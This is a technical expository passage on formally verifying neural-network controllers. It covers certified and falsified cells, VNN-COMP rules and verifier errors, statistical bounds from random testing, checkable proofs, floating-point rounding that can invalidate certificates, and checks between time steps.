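Suppose a proof assumes that disturbances never reduce a car's braking below 2 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the car stops within 25 metres, so the proof certifies a start 28 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 1.6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres and crashes. The certificate still holds for dry roads, but the start is unresolved if the safety question includes rain.

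If the proofs and the simulations use different models, pruning can hide failures. Cai and colleagues' braking controller had crashes in 154 more cells when it acted 5 times a second instead of 20, so proofs for the faster version don't justify skipping any cell in a search for crashes by the slower one. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists more ordinary causes of such a mismatch. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. The export can change how the input is scaled or how image borders are treated, and the proof then applies to a different network from the one in use. A mismatch in the safety requirement can cause false alarms instead. If the proofs require a gap above zero but the simulator flags every gap under half a metre as a failure, some safe runs from certified cells will look like counterexamples.

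A counterexample has to start in the permitted set, use permitted disturbances and break the requirement again when rerun. Rounding complicates this, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on a yearly contest for verifiers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specified limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct.

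The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software version. If the output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the opposite. If a simulated car hits the obstacle by a ten-millionth of a metre in 32-bit arithmetic but stops just short of it in 64-bit arithmetic, its cell should likewise stay unresolved until a clearer failure turns up.

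### What follows from a mixed map

One replayed counterexample refutes the claim that the controller is safe from every permitted starting state, because the run begins in one of those states and fails. This is true regardless of the quality of the certificates or any gaps between the cells.

Proving the controller safe from every starting state requires a certificate for every cell. If even one cell in 10,000 is unresolved, the proof is incomplete, no matter how small that cell is or how many simulations from it have ended safely.

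Most maps contain cells of all three kinds and prove safety only for the certified part. An engineer can use this result, for example, by letting the controller take over only from certified states. Akinwande and colleagues treat a whole cell as unsafe once they find one failing run in it. This excludes some safe starting states but never adds an unsafe one to the certified part.

The map also limits the probability of failure to the share of runs that start outside the certified cells.

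### Why a false certificate is worse than none

Skipping soundly certified cells can't cause a failure to be missed, because every starting state that leads to a failure lies in a cell the falsifier still has to search. The falsifier may, however, miss failures in the cells it searches.

A false certificate removes that protection. Suppose one start in 1,000 fails in some cell. Without a certificate, 5,000 random simulations in the cell would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a failure. With a false certificate, the falsifier runs no simulations there, so it cannot find one. Anyone who reads the map will also believe that the cell is safe. A false counterexample does less harm, because replaying it shows that it is false.

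The scoring at VNN-COMP is correspondingly harsh. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150.

One precaution is to run some simulations in certified cells and compare them with the computed bounds at every step, instead of only checking for crashes. In the first section, a car started between 20.4 and 21.0 metres from an obstacle, and the analysis put it between 19.89 and 20.505 metres away after one step. If a simulated car is 19.8 metres away at that point, either the analysis or the simulator has a bug, even if the car later stops safely. ACT, one of the verifiers in the 2026 contest, makes this kind of comparison for single networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

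### What a search that finds nothing adds

Simulations can't certify an unresolved cell, but they make a large failure region in it unlikely. If failing starts fill a share v of the cell, m independent and uniformly random starts all miss them with probability

(1 − v)^m.

If a fraction v of the starts in a cell fail, 5,000 random starts all miss the failures about 0.7 per cent of the time for v = 0.001 and 61 per cent of the time for v = 0.0001. (If the disturbances vary too, v is the probability that a random combination of start and disturbances fails.) With many variables, even a fairly wide region can fill a tiny share of the cell. A region one tenth as wide as the cell in each of six variables fills a millionth of it, and 5,000 random starts miss it 99.5 per cent of the time.

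Small chances of a miss also add up across cells. If each of 1,000 cells had a failure region with v = 0.001, then 5,000 starts per cell would miss about seven of the regions. On the braking grid, one cell that passed 5,000 simulations in the first study turned out to contain a crash.

The earlier rule for when to stop random testing can be turned round to cover all the unresolved cells together. Let u be the probability that a run starts in one of them, and assume for now that there are no falsified cells. Suppose that n independent runs from the unresolved cells, drawn with the same probabilities as in real use, are all safe. If more than about 3/n of such runs failed, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about e^(−3), or 0.05. With 95 per cent confidence, the controller's overall probability of failure is therefore below about

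3u/n.

For u = 0.1 and n = 3,000, the limit is 0.0001, which is consistent with the 2,995 runs the stopping rule required. If there are falsified cells, the engineer has to add the probability of failing from those cells to this limit.

Guided searches don't support this limit, because they use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If a falsifier guided by the robustness score runs 2,900 of its 3,000 simulations in a region that holds 1 per cent of the unresolved probability, only 100 runs are left for the other 99 per cent. Even if those 100 were independent and random, they would show only that the failure rate there is below about 3 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent that 3/n gives for 3,000 runs.

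Random runs can also mislead if the program uses them to sort the cells. Suppose half of the starts in each of 1,000 cells fail, and the program runs one simulation per cell. About 500 cells have a failing run and become falsified. The other 500 are unresolved, and their 500 runs contain no failures, so the formula gives a failure rate below 0.6 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent. To avoid this, the program has to fix the list of unresolved cells first and then draw new runs from them.

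Even a very thorough guided search can miss failures. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers to give wrong answers on 260 chosen inputs and right answers on the inputs around them. They then attacked each case with 1,000 gradient searches of 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted failures. They had trained the classifiers to resist attacks, so failures in ordinary controllers are probably easier to find. But a falsifier can run for millions of steps in a small cell and still miss a failure.

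### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

Zhou and colleagues planted these failures to test verifiers. A sound verifier can't prove such a network safe, but three of the four they tested (alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) wrongly reported such networks as safe in some cases. The fourth, PyRAT, did not.

The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library they used to compute bounds. For layers that slide a window across an image and average the values inside it, the library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who had used one verifier to check the other could have seen them agree on a false proof. Because every cell in a map involves the same controller, a bug in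 the handling of one type of layer could affect every certificate.

The results of VNN-COMP 2026 suggest that such bugs are still common. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 such answers, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, gave one, compared with 3,164 correct answers in the main track. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its makers say they had an AI model write the code. Tools can improve quickly. SobolBox went from 437 such answers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) to two a year later.

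These counts include missing counterexamples, so they don't measure false proofs alone. They may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on another tool to find a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proving every property in one set of problems. No other tool could refute any of them, and it emerged only later that a fault involving an outside solver had made the proofs unsound.

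### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. The cell [−0.5, 0.5] in the one-variable example shows how this works. The proof has to rule out any x in the cell whose next state is −0.75 or less, and it does so in two cases:

- If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the next state is x. A failure would need x ≤ −0.75, while the edge of the cell gives −x ≤ 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.25, which is false.
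- If x is zero or positive, the next state is 0. A failure would need 0 ≤ −0.75, which is also false.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every sign x can have and that each one ends in a contradiction. Most of a verifier's complexity is in choosing the cases and the inequalities to add, and the checker doesn't have to do either. For a large network, the proof lists a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker multiplies and adds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for such a check grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. If the checker uses exact fractions, it can't accept a false proof because of rounding in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions so that nobody has to trust the solver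 that found the proof.

Marabou was the first of these verifiers to produce proofs, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). If rounding leads Marabou to a wrong "safe" verdict, the proof fails its check and the user gets a warning. The original checker was a C++ program that also used rounded arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a replacement in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove their code correct.

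Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer extended the idea to other verifiers in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Their checker has about 800 lines of code, while leading verifiers have around 20,000. It takes a tree of cases, each of which fixes the signs of some ReLU inputs, and solves a linear program for each case at the end of a branch. On 400 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, NeuralSAT and the new checker together proved and checked 363, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker. The new checker reduces the amount of code that must be trusted, but its results still depend on a commercial linear-programming solver being correct.

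A counterexample is a single input, but a proof of safety can be very long. If every safe network had a short proof that a program could check quickly, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shortened proofs by 37 to 82 per cent by removing facts that the argument didn't need. This cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent but added 7 to 20 per cent to verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that writing proofs can also slow a verifier down, because it has to switch off shortcuts that the proof format doesn't support.

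Most of this work concerns single networks. A proof about a closed loop must also justify the bounds on the physics and show that each step starts from every state the previous step could reach. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, makes a start on these problems. It uses the proof assistant Lean to check bounds from outside verifiers, and it includes safety examples from control. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require a proof for every "safe" verdict.

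### Rounding in the deployed controller

A correct proof usually describes a network that computes with exact numbers, while the controller in a real car rounds after almost every operation. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but a computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because it can't store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. If a controller calculated its braking command this way, with 1 meaning full braking, the real car would not brake at all, even though the proof described a car that brakes fully.

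Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built handwritten-digit classifiers with hidden switches of this kind. One classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another had a switch that depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and software. In one setup, its accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. All eight verifiers in the study missed the precision switch and the hardest of the addition-order switches.

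These networks were sabotaged on purpose. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters in ordinary networks, using a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for image changes between 4 × 10^(−8) and 2 × 10^(−6) in size. The usual limits for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, and a search at those sizes found no false certificates.

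Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the rounding errors became about a million times larger, and the certificates for at least 24 of the 9,549 certified images were false. On similarly altered versions of the other two classifiers, at least 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. An engineer whose controller contains very large values that nearly cancel therefore has reason to worry about rounding, even if nobody has tampered with the controller.

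Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the network's outputs and to certify an input only if its safety margin is larger than that. Most of the networks lost few certificates as a result. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, though not the Python program that applies it. A closed-loop analysis could treat the largest possible rounding error in each command as another disturbance. Szász and colleagues suggest another approach for hardware that always performs the same operations in the same order. On such hardware, ordinary bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Either way, the falsifier should run the deployed version of the controller, since a simulation in different arithmetic can miss failures that rounding causes.

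### Between the time steps

Many proofs check the state only at the end of each time step, so they can miss a failure in between. In Clavière and colleagues' encounters, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. If they fly straight at each other, the distance between them shrinks by 1,300 feet per second. With one check per second, they could be 650 feet apart at one check, pass each other, and be 650 feet apart again at the next, so neither check would show a violation. Clavière and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the motion at every instant.

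A safety margin can also close the gap. Checks are one second apart, so every moment is within half a second of one, and in half a second the distance between these aircraft can shrink by at most 650 feet. If they are more than 1,150 feet apart at every check, they stay more than 500 feet apart throughout. A margin that large would leave many safe encounters uncertified. With 20 checks a second, the required distance falls to 532.5 feet, but the analysis then has 20 times as many steps over which its bounds can loosen. The braking car needs no margin because its distance to the obstacle can only shrink until it stops, so the distance within each step is smallest at the end, where the analysis checks it.
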